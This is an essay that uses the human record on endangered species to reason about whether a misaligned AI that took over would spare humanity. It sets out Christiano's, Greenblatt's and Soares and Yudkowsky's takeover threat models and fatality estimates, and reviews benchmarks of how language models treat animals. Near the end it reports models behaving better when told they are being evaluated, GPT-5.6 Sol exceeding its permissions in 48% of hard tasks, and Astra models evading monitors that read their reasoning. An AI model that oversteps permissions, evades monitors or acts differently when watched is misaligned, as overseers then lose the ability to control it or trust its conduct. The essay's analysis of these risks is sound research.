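OECD's *The biodiversity finance landscape and policy context* finds that estimates consistently show far more money going to activities that harm nature than to protecting it. Carbon Brief notes in *84% of nations miss deadline to identify 'nature-harming' subsidies by 2025* that there is no single definition of a harmful subsidy, and the United Nations' figure of $2.4 trillion is much larger than the Paulson Institute's because it includes support for fossil fuels, transport and construction. Governments subsidise diesel because they care more about cheap fuel than about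 fish, not because they want to kill fish. An AI could treat people badly for the same kind of reason while still being slightly fond of them.

According to the Paulson Institute (2025), reforming subsidies to farming, fisheries and forestry could close half the gap between what the world spends on biodiversity and what it needs to spend. The institute's chairman, former US Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson, said what is missing is "not knowledge, it's leadership and government action".

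### Why a positive share did not save every species

Suppose a country spends $1 million a year on wildlife and has four endangered species. Protecting a frog costs $100,000 a year, an owl $200,000 and a bear $700,000. The fourth is a river fish, which would survive only if the government shut down a dam at a cost of $1.5 million a year. The country saves the first three and loses the fish. Its citizens may be just as fond of the fish as of the frog, but saving the fish would cost more than they are willing to spend on all four species.

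The frog might die out too if its only pond belongs to a farmer who could earn $5,000 by draining it. The public would be willing to pay twenty times that to keep the pond, but this won't save the frog unless somebody makes the farmer an offer or a law forbids the drainage.

The real cases followed the same pattern. Protecting the vaquita would cost Mexico's public little, but fishermen and the government make the decisions. Saving the Arabian oryx was relatively cheap because breeders could keep it in other countries, where poachers and ministers in Oman had no control over it.

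As a rough rule, a species survives if *k* > *c*, where *k* is the largest share of resources the decision-maker would give up to keep the species, and *c* is the share needed to keep it. Both refer to one species and one decision-maker. Even if people on average would give up a lot to protect nature as a whole, a farmer's *k* for a particular frog can be zero.

### What would sparing people cost an AI?

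Christiano is hopeful mainly because he thinks *c* is tiny. He guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Sparing people would mainly slow the AI down. An AI that built factories as fast as possible would wreck the climate, and keeping the Earth habitable might delay it by closer to a month than a year. If the resources within its reach would otherwise last ten billion years, a month's delay would lose it about one part in 120 billion of them.

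Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, reaches a similar figure in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI by less than a month and use well under a billionth of its long-run resources. Preserving the whole Earth would take more resources than keeping people in shelters. Scanning people's brains and simulating them on computers might take only about a trillionth.

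On these figures, an AI with a *k* of one millionth would value people's survival at least a thousand times more than it cost. People have valued few endangered animals that highly relative to the cost of saving them.

Soares gives several reasons for an indifferent AI to kill people. It could burn the living world for energy, and people could build a second superintelligence that might threaten it. He also points out that the number of horses fell sharply after cars replaced them, and that many of the remaining horses are alive because some people like them. Christiano replies that the energy is negligible, and that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make humans harmless using much less than a trillionth of its resources. If he is right, the outcome depends on whether the AI has even a slight preference for or against people.

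An impatient AI could lose much more from delay. At a discount rate of 5% a year, waiting a month loses about 0.4% of the value of everything it hopes to gain, which is four million times a billionth. Colin Clark's whale owner killed the whales for a similar reason. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs would have less reason to seize power, because much of the gain would come late, and would be more willing to make deals with people.

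Competition could also make an AI lose more by sparing people. A few days' delay would hardly matter to a single AI that controls everything, but an AI with a rival could lose most of its future resources if the rival got ahead in that time. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Whaling captains faced similar but milder competition.

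One commenter on Greenblatt's post argues that an agent with a slight preference for something won't necessarily spend a small share of its resources on it. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might mildly prefer a living Earth to a dead one but prefer an extra galaxy to either. Even a billionth of the reachable universe could be a galaxy, with perhaps a hundred billion stars.

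Greenblatt answers that he defines slight caring as being willing to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, so the peach buyer doesn't care about apples in this sense. He also observes that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His reply is sound, but it depends on whether an AI would have this kind of motive. The commenter thinks such a motive is natural for humans but doesn't suit machines trained to maximise a reward.

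### How common is slight kindness?

Christiano argues that minds with many messy preferences have many chances to include a kind one. For example, if a mind had 1,000 independent drives, and each had a 0.1% chance of including some concern for weak agents, the chance that at least one did would be 63% (1 − 0.999^1000). He also thinks that evolution or training would hardly ever remove such a small concern, because acting on it takes almost no resources.

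Yudkowsky believes that human kindness came from a long list of accidents. Early humans needed to trade favours, for instance, and they used empathy to predict each other. He thinks machines are very unlikely to repeat that history. But Christiano argues from the same list that if there are ten separate routes to kindness, other minds will probably have taken some of them or found others. He can see how someone might put the chance that an AI would care a little as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

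He adds that AIs learn by imitating people and that their trainers reward them for seeming kind. But he concedes that evolution shaped human kindness when humans were not yet very intelligent, whereas developers keep training AIs as the AIs become more capable. If kindness is a significant handicap during enough of that training, it will eventually disappear.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online companion page to Soares and Yudkowsky's book, argues that AIs are unlikely to pick up preferences from whatever ideas they come across. It attributes this tendency in people to a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure and tribal life.

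Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, worries that an AI might start out with something like concern for others and lose it by thinking harder. He compares this to people who no longer make offerings to the gods because they have decided that "gods" is a bad description of the world, not because they have become callous. An AI might reach the same conclusion about "what humans want". Christiano doubts that humans would drop 99% of their kindness towards existing creatures if they had long enough to reflect, and thinks most people would doubt it too.

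Neither side has much evidence. Christiano's critics point out that humans are only one species, which is a tiny sample, but the critics are extrapolating to minds that nobody has observed. The record on animals gives Christiano some support, because slight concern for weak species has lasted through large gains in human knowledge, but it doesn't show whether that concern would last through much larger gains.

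The argument from many drives can also count against human survival. A mind with thousands of small preferences might have one for leaving people alone and others for improving them, and a *k* of one millionth would not help people much if the mind had a stronger preference for using the Earth for something else.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Based on these considerations, Greenblatt estimates that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill about half of all people on average and have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction. He calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative.

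He starts with deaths from rapid industrial expansion:

- He puts the chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive at 85%. Some of them would have this motive only because others, such as aliens, might reward them for it, which would be restraint without kindness.
- He thinks there is a 20% chance that a small motive won't be enough, because of impatience, competition or simple failure to act on it. That leaves 85% × 80%, or about 70%, in which people are safe from this danger.
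- He allows a 30% chance that the AIs care enough to give up more than a thousandth of their resources. This possibility, and the chance that they don't want to expand quickly, bring the 70% up to about 75%.

The remaining 25% is his estimate of the chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity. He then adds two other causes.

| Cause of death | How deadly Greenblatt expects it to be | Chance of extinction |
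|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die | 15% |
| AIs that actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts | About 25% of people die on average, if expansion hasn't caused extinction | 5% |

The chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds another 26%. The expected share of people who die is therefore about 50%. Christiano's 50% is the chance that billions die, so the match between the two numbers is partly a coincidence.

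Each input is a guess, and some of them change the result a lot. If the chance of a small motive were 10% instead of 85%, people would be safe from industrial expansion in only about 8% of cases, or slightly more with his adjustments. Soares and Yudkowsky would choose a low number here, which explains much of the difference between their forecast and his. Deaths during a takeover depend less on kindness, because an AI still fighting for control may have a lot to lose by sparing people.

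People spend 0.07% to 0.08% of their income on wild species, just below the 0.1% that Greenblatt treats as a large motive. With a motive of that size, people have saved dozens of bird and mammal species since 1993 but lost about 15 others. People would be in a better position than those 15 species if sparing people took only a billionth of an AI's resources, but in a similar position if rival AIs were racing each other.

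### What would it mean to be preserved?

Greenblatt's definition of death includes an AI changing people without their informed consent, if they would consider the change as bad as dying or if it made them very different people. It also includes scanning people into computers if they would object on reflection. He wanted the definition to cover strange outcomes that he thinks are unlikely, such as an AI rewiring everyone's brain to approve of it.

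Soares and Yudkowsky's main reply to Christiano is that an AI could care slightly about people but not in the right way. It might grant every wish, including one for humanity's destruction. It might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s, or decide that all animals count almost equally and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. They offer these as examples, not predictions, of the many forms slight caring could take, and they think very few would be good for people.

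They also argue that an agent's strong preferences change how it acts on its weaker ones. Many people want to preserve nature, but not all of it. Given the power, even keen conservationists might eliminate the mosquitoes that kill children, or at least anaesthetise animals that parasites are eating alive. Soares says that an AI with a similar attitude to humanity would produce a "facsimile", which he doesn't count as survival.

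He doubts that even humans are pseudokind in the strict sense. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into wiser creatures that understood friendship. An agent may do nothing to satisfy the preferences of the weak if it prefers a similar outcome.

Christiano replies that ordinary people don't help in this way. If the creatures they are trying to help hate the proposal, most people try something else. He imagines a weak species that can talk and is wondering whether humans are about to murder it. Humans with no reason to kill it and a slight wish to be nice would probably leave it alone, and they wouldn't need a complete theory of its deepest values to do so. He thinks only a few people, such as some utilitarians, would force others into a future that those others considered as bad as death.

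Soares answers that the danger is more gradual. People's preferences are inconsistent, so they might agree to every step and end up with an outcome they would never have chosen at the start. But he also moved a little towards Christiano's view during the exchange, and now gives more weight to the possibility that a misaligned AI would keep people alive and warp them instead of killing them.

The record on animals gives each of them some support. Conservationists routinely do things that wild animals would resist, such as penning them, moving them, choosing their mates and killing their predators, usually to help the species. A team trying to save the vaquita caught a female that died within hours. Christiano can fairly object that people, unlike vaquitas, can explain what they want. But people already know that hens want nests and that lame chickens choose painkillers, and most farms have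 changed little as a result. Being able to explain what one wants helps only if the powerful agent is willing to make sacrifices to provide it.

Conservationists also measure success by the species as a whole, which they can rate as doing well even when few of its members are left. The Arabian oryx, for example, is now listed as only Near Threatened, with just over 1,200 mature animals in the wild. If an AI preserved humanity to the same standard, it could let all but about one in seven million people die.

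## How far does the human record carry over to AI?

People design AI and have a say in what it learns to value, whereas nobody designed human beings, and animals had no say in human values. An AI could therefore treat people much better than people have treated animals. It could also treat people worse, because some of the things that have protected animals may be missing with AI.

### How AI differs from people

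Language models learn mostly from human writing, which usually assumes that people matter. This favours people, but the advantage isn't certain, because a model can learn to predict what a kind person would say without acquiring that person's motives.

Developers then reward models for helpful conduct and try to train harmful conduct out of them. This also favours people, provided the training rewards the right thing. A model that behaved well only when checked could earn the same rewards as one that always behaved well. But developers can at least test a model and change it before giving it any power, which no animal could do with humans.

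People can also talk to AI systems, which removes an obstacle that prevents trade between humans and ants. In *We Don't Trade with Ants* (2023), the AI researcher Katja Grace responds to the common claim that a superintelligence would no more trade with humans than humans trade with ants. She argues that ants could do plenty of useful work for people, such as cleaning narrow pipes, and that people could easily give them food in return. The trade doesn't happen because nobody can explain the job to an ant or rely on it to keep a bargain.

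Grace is right about the ants, but being able to bargain helps only those who have something to offer. An AI that could do every human job more cheaply would gain little from hiring people. Many colonised peoples lost their land even though they could talk and trade with their colonisers.

Other differences make an AI less likely to be kind to people. If human sympathy for animals is partly a by-product of caring for babies, an AI would lack that source of sympathy because it has no young. Van Belle lists eight moral principles that a superintelligence might hold, and has low confidence that it would favour its relatives. If it did not, people could not expect special treatment for having created it. Van Belle also has low confidence that morality rises with sentience, but high confidence that a superintelligence might treat people well in the hope that its own successor would treat it well.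 These ratings are subjective, and Van Belle acknowledges that there is no empirical evidence for any of the principles.

People also have selfish reasons to look after nature. A farmer who kills all the bees may lose the crop, and a factory owner breathes the air the factory pollutes. An AI needs electricity and cooling, but it doesn't need pollination or clean rivers. For now it also needs people to build power stations and make chips, so it has a selfish reason to keep them alive until machines can do that work.

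People's dispositions vary, but copies of a single AI model have much the same ones. Much of the protection that animals have began with a few unusual people, such as Alfred Newton, who persuaded others. If an AI model is kind, almost every copy will be kind, but if it is indifferent to people, there may be no dissenting copies to argue for them.

### Different lessons from the same animals

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell asks whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. He calls this the "gorilla problem" because the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans, and gorillas now survive only as far as humans allow. Most people wish gorillas no harm, and Russell's argument doesn't require an AI to wish people harm. He worries that the weaker species no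 longer decides its own future. Since people design AI, he proposes building machines that are uncertain what people want, and that therefore ask, and let people switch them off.

Other animals offer more hopeful examples, which suggest that a misaligned AI would be more likely to cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them than to destroy them. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, apparently because both species benefit, as the wolves keep other predators away and find rodents more easily near the monkeys. Swimmers and jellyfish can hurt each other, but people usually swim somewhere else. Nearly all plankton live and die without anyone noticing. On this view, greater capability needn't make disaster more likely, because it makes cooperation and avoidance easier as well as conquest.

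This argument is right that conflict is only one of many ways species live together. But counting species makes indifference look safer than it is. People have little use for most of the places where plankton live, but people themselves live on land, among mines and power lines that an AI might want. People were mostly indifferent to the rainforest animals whose habitat they cleared. Avoidance also depends partly on fear of retaliation, and an AI has less to fear as its advantage grows.

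At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts so that it would really care about people. He said that a baby and its mother were the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He admitted that he didn't know how to give AI such instincts.

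Hinton's proposal to build care into AI assumes that care does not come with intelligence. Developers would have to deliberately supply what evolution gave humans. At the same conference, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with this framing and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Her objection has some force, because good mothers often overrule their children. Maternal care is also selective, and many animals devoted to their own young ignore or kill the young of others.

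### What language models say about animals

Language models already make recommendations and decisions that affect animals, so researchers can study how a nonhuman mind weighs the interests of weaker creatures. In an early attempt, *The Case for Animal-Friendly AI* (Ghose, Tse and colleagues, 2024) asked GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 questions about 17 kinds of animal, then had GPT-4 score the answers from 0 to 100 for how well they considered the animal's point of view. When the models answered as the public would, their answers scored 92 for dogs, 45 for pigs and 23 for shrimp. These were trial runs of a method, but people often rank these animals in the same order.

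Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, gave 17 models 1,003 statements that treated animals as things to use, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models classed 86% of the statements as speciesist but only 34% as morally wrong. They condemned fur (49%) more often than meat (28%), much as Western societies do. The researchers conclude that the problem is "evaluative rather than epistemic": the models recognise speciesism but often don't object to it. However, the researchers treat condemnation as the correct answer, and many thoughtful people would not call a leather jacket wrong.

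More capable models did not consistently do better. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet condemned 30% of the statements, while its successors Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 condemned 19% and 21%. Condemnation also fell across the three successive versions of Google's Gemini. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, came second to last, but DeepSeek's reasoning model condemned more statements than its ordinary one.

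The same study gave seven models questions that psychologists had already put to people. On the six-statement speciesism scale, the models scored between 1.8 and 3.3 out of 7, while Americans averaged about 3.6. But when the models had to choose which sinking boat to rescue, they nearly always saved one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs, a stronger preference for humans than American adults or children showed.

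A third set of questions may explain the difference. When a human and a chimpanzee had equal mental abilities and only one could have a life-saving medicine, the models showed no preference. When the chimpanzee was more able, five of the seven models favoured the chimpanzee. People favoured the human every time. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that models give weight to mental ability and not to species itself. This would be fairer to chimpanzees, but it isn't reassuring for people, who would be less able than a superintelligence. However, the questions may have encouraged the models to use mental ability by drawing attention to it.

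### What models do when an animal is in the way

According to Faunalytics' *CompassionBench*, almost any AI will say it cares about animals, because that is the expected answer. It may act differently. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten models book trips for customers who never mentioned animal welfare. A customer might ask for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, where the options included a bullfight, a flamenco show and five others. Across 13 such requests, choosing at random would have avoided harmful attractions 65% of the time.

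None of the models did better than that. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest, at 64.7%, and GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 came last, at 19%. The researchers made the harmful option the best match for the request, so a low score may reflect a tendency to satisfy the customer more than disregard for the bull. They haven't yet tested human travel agents on the same requests.

The models' scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points when the instructions described the travel company as one that cares about people, animals and places. The two oldest models gained least. GPT-4.1 rose from about 37% to 54%, while the much newer GPT-5.5 started at 19% and gained at least 69 points. In this comparison, the more advanced model was worse for animals when nobody mentioned them but better when the company was described as caring about them. It seems better at serving whoever gives the instructions.

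Models also tended to avoid an attraction when much of what people write and search for about it concerns its animal welfare problems. Together, the ten models avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but avoided a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. The pattern is uncertain because there were only 13 requests, but it is what one would expect if models pick up their concern for animals from human writing.

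*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models would use fuel to spare an animal. Nine models each drove a pair of tractors on a simulated farm. Whenever an animal stood in the way, the model could drive over it with no loss of fuel or go around it, which usually took 2 units. The tractors had enough fuel to bring in the whole harvest without hitting anything. Hitting a rock used up 10 units, and the models almost never did so, which shows that they understood the choice.

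One set of instructions told the models that their score depended on crops, teamwork and their morality. It didn't define morality or mention animals. The other set left morality out. The table gives the share of encounters in which each model drove over the animal. (It omits Claude Sonnet 5, because its second run went wrong.)

| Model | Instructions mention morality | Instructions leave it out |
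|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The last two models, which cannot reason before they answer, drove over nearly every animal with or without a moral instruction. The other six spared far more animals when the instructions mentioned morality. When the researchers turned off reasoning in Claude Haiku 4.5, it drove over 94% of the animals despite the moral instruction. Reasoning apparently helped the models work out that a moral driver would spare a pig, but it rarely led them to spare one when the instructions didn't mention morality. This fits Hume's view that reason alone does not motivate action.

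People run over things in computer games too, and the study had no human players for comparison. The models' restraint also varied greatly with the setup. Removing four lines about how the tractor works cut the rate at which Claude Sonnet 5 drove over animals from 18% to 3%. When going around an animal took 8 units of fuel instead of 1, the rate rose from 17% to 39%. All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, which suggests that they were partly protecting the farmer's property.

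Capability didn't predict which models were gentlest. Claude Sonnet 5 killed more often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Opus 4.8, the most considerate travel agent, killed only 0.6% of the time in a side test with the moral instruction, however much it reasoned. But doing well on one test doesn't guarantee doing well on the other, since Gemini 2.5 Flash was both the best travel agent and the worst tractor driver of the four models that took both tests.

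### Kindness as a product of training

Training can make a model kinder to animals without making it more capable, which would be hard if capability produced kindness. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 3,000 artificial documents in which respected institutions treated animal welfare as a normal part of good decision-making. None of the documents told the model to care about animals. The model then scored 77% on a 26-question test of moral reasoning about animals, compared with 40% for a version trained on questions and answers. Its general abilities stayed about the same.

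The comparison favoured the documents, which contained about 27 times as much relevant text. Their advantage also disappeared after the model trained on 5,000 unrelated examples. The wording of training text can matter too. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) varied the wording of passages about animal welfare one feature at a time, and found that nine of ten features shifted a small model's stance.

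Training can also change a model's view of animals by accident. Developers often train models not to claim that they are conscious, partly because such claims can feed users' delusions. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) examined the side effects of this training in three small open models in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*. They removed the internal signal that makes each model refuse harmful requests, and compared the altered version, a stand-in for a model without safety training, with the original.

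On a scale from 0 to 10 for having minds, the ordinary models rated animals 4.04 on average, while 500 people rated them 6.25. Removing the signal raised the models' average to 5.59. It didn't significantly change their ratings of human minds or their ability to work out what people believe, so a model can be good at predicting minds while giving animals low ratings for having them.

Removing the signal isn't the same as never having trained for safety, and the study measured what models said about animals, not how they treated them. Still, it suggests that people who design AI have less control over it than they seem to. The developers were trying to change what the models said about themselves, and probably also changed what the models said about animals.

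### Are newer models better behaved?

OpenAI has compared how its successive models treat the people they work for. One test gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would exceed their permissions. OpenAI reports that, without the safeguards it adds for real users, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. This improvement may not come from greater intelligence, because OpenAI designed the test after a real incident, and developers usually try to train out the faults they know about.

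GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its permission in almost half of those difficult tasks, but it was also one of the gentlest tractor drivers when its instructions mentioned morality. A model can be considerate in one situation and overstep in another, so no single score can measure how kind it is.

### What a direct test would need

A model's stated attitudes are its answers to questions about animals. Its trained conduct is how it behaves in situations where developers have shaped its behaviour and can still correct it. Its conduct with real power is how it would behave if nobody could stop it. These can differ, as they can in people. Ethics professors condemned eating meat more often than their colleagues did but ate about as much of it, and governments that had promised to conserve whales let their fleets keep killing them.

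The history of whales and hens shows how people treated animals when they had real power over them. Tests of language models can't yet show the equivalent, because researchers can always switch the model off. Models also behave better when told what is being scored. In the tractor game, Brazilek and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 drove its tractor over 19% of the animals in one set of runs, 10% when told it was in an evaluation, and less than 1% when told that its treatment of animals counted.

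Comparing an old model with a new one can't isolate the effect of capability either, because developers change many things at once. In a hypothetical case, a small model trained on 1,000 examples of considerate behaviour spares 40% of the animals, and a large model trained on 10,000 spares 80%. If a second small model trained on the same 10,000 examples spares 75%, the extra training explains 35 points of the 40-point difference, and capability explains at most 5.

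A fair test would therefore compare models of different sizes while holding several things fixed:

- **Training:** every model learns from the same text and receives the same rewards, including everything that bears on animals or morality.
- **Instructions:** none of the models hears anything about morality or animal welfare that the others don't.
- **Cost:** sparing an animal takes the same share of each model's resources, since a more capable model may otherwise find kindness cheaper.
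- **Suspicion:** the models are equally unlikely to think that they are in a test.

Researchers could also separate knowledge from capability by giving half of the models at each size accurate information about what the animals feel. If the larger models spared more animals even without this information, that would be evidence that capability has its own effect. If only the informed models spared more, knowledge would be the better explanation.

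*The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* proposes a setting in which a capable household robot shares a home with a simple cleaning robot, a toy robot that keeps breaking down and a simulated pet that sometimes needs charging. The capable robot's rewards depend only on how well the household runs, and no rule covers how it treats the others. Researchers could use this setting to see whether it lets the pet reach the charger even though charging uses electricity and earns the robot no reward. The proposal reports no results, and its passing score requires the robot to use and control the weaker machines as well as care for them, so passing would not show that the robot was kind.

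The hardest thing to keep equal between smaller and larger models may be how strongly they suspect they are being tested. OpenAI reports that its Astra models could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, mostly in tests where researchers had instructed them to. A more capable model is also likely to be better at recognising a test. If the larger models spared more animals, researchers would have to find out whether they were kinder or had just realised they were being observed.
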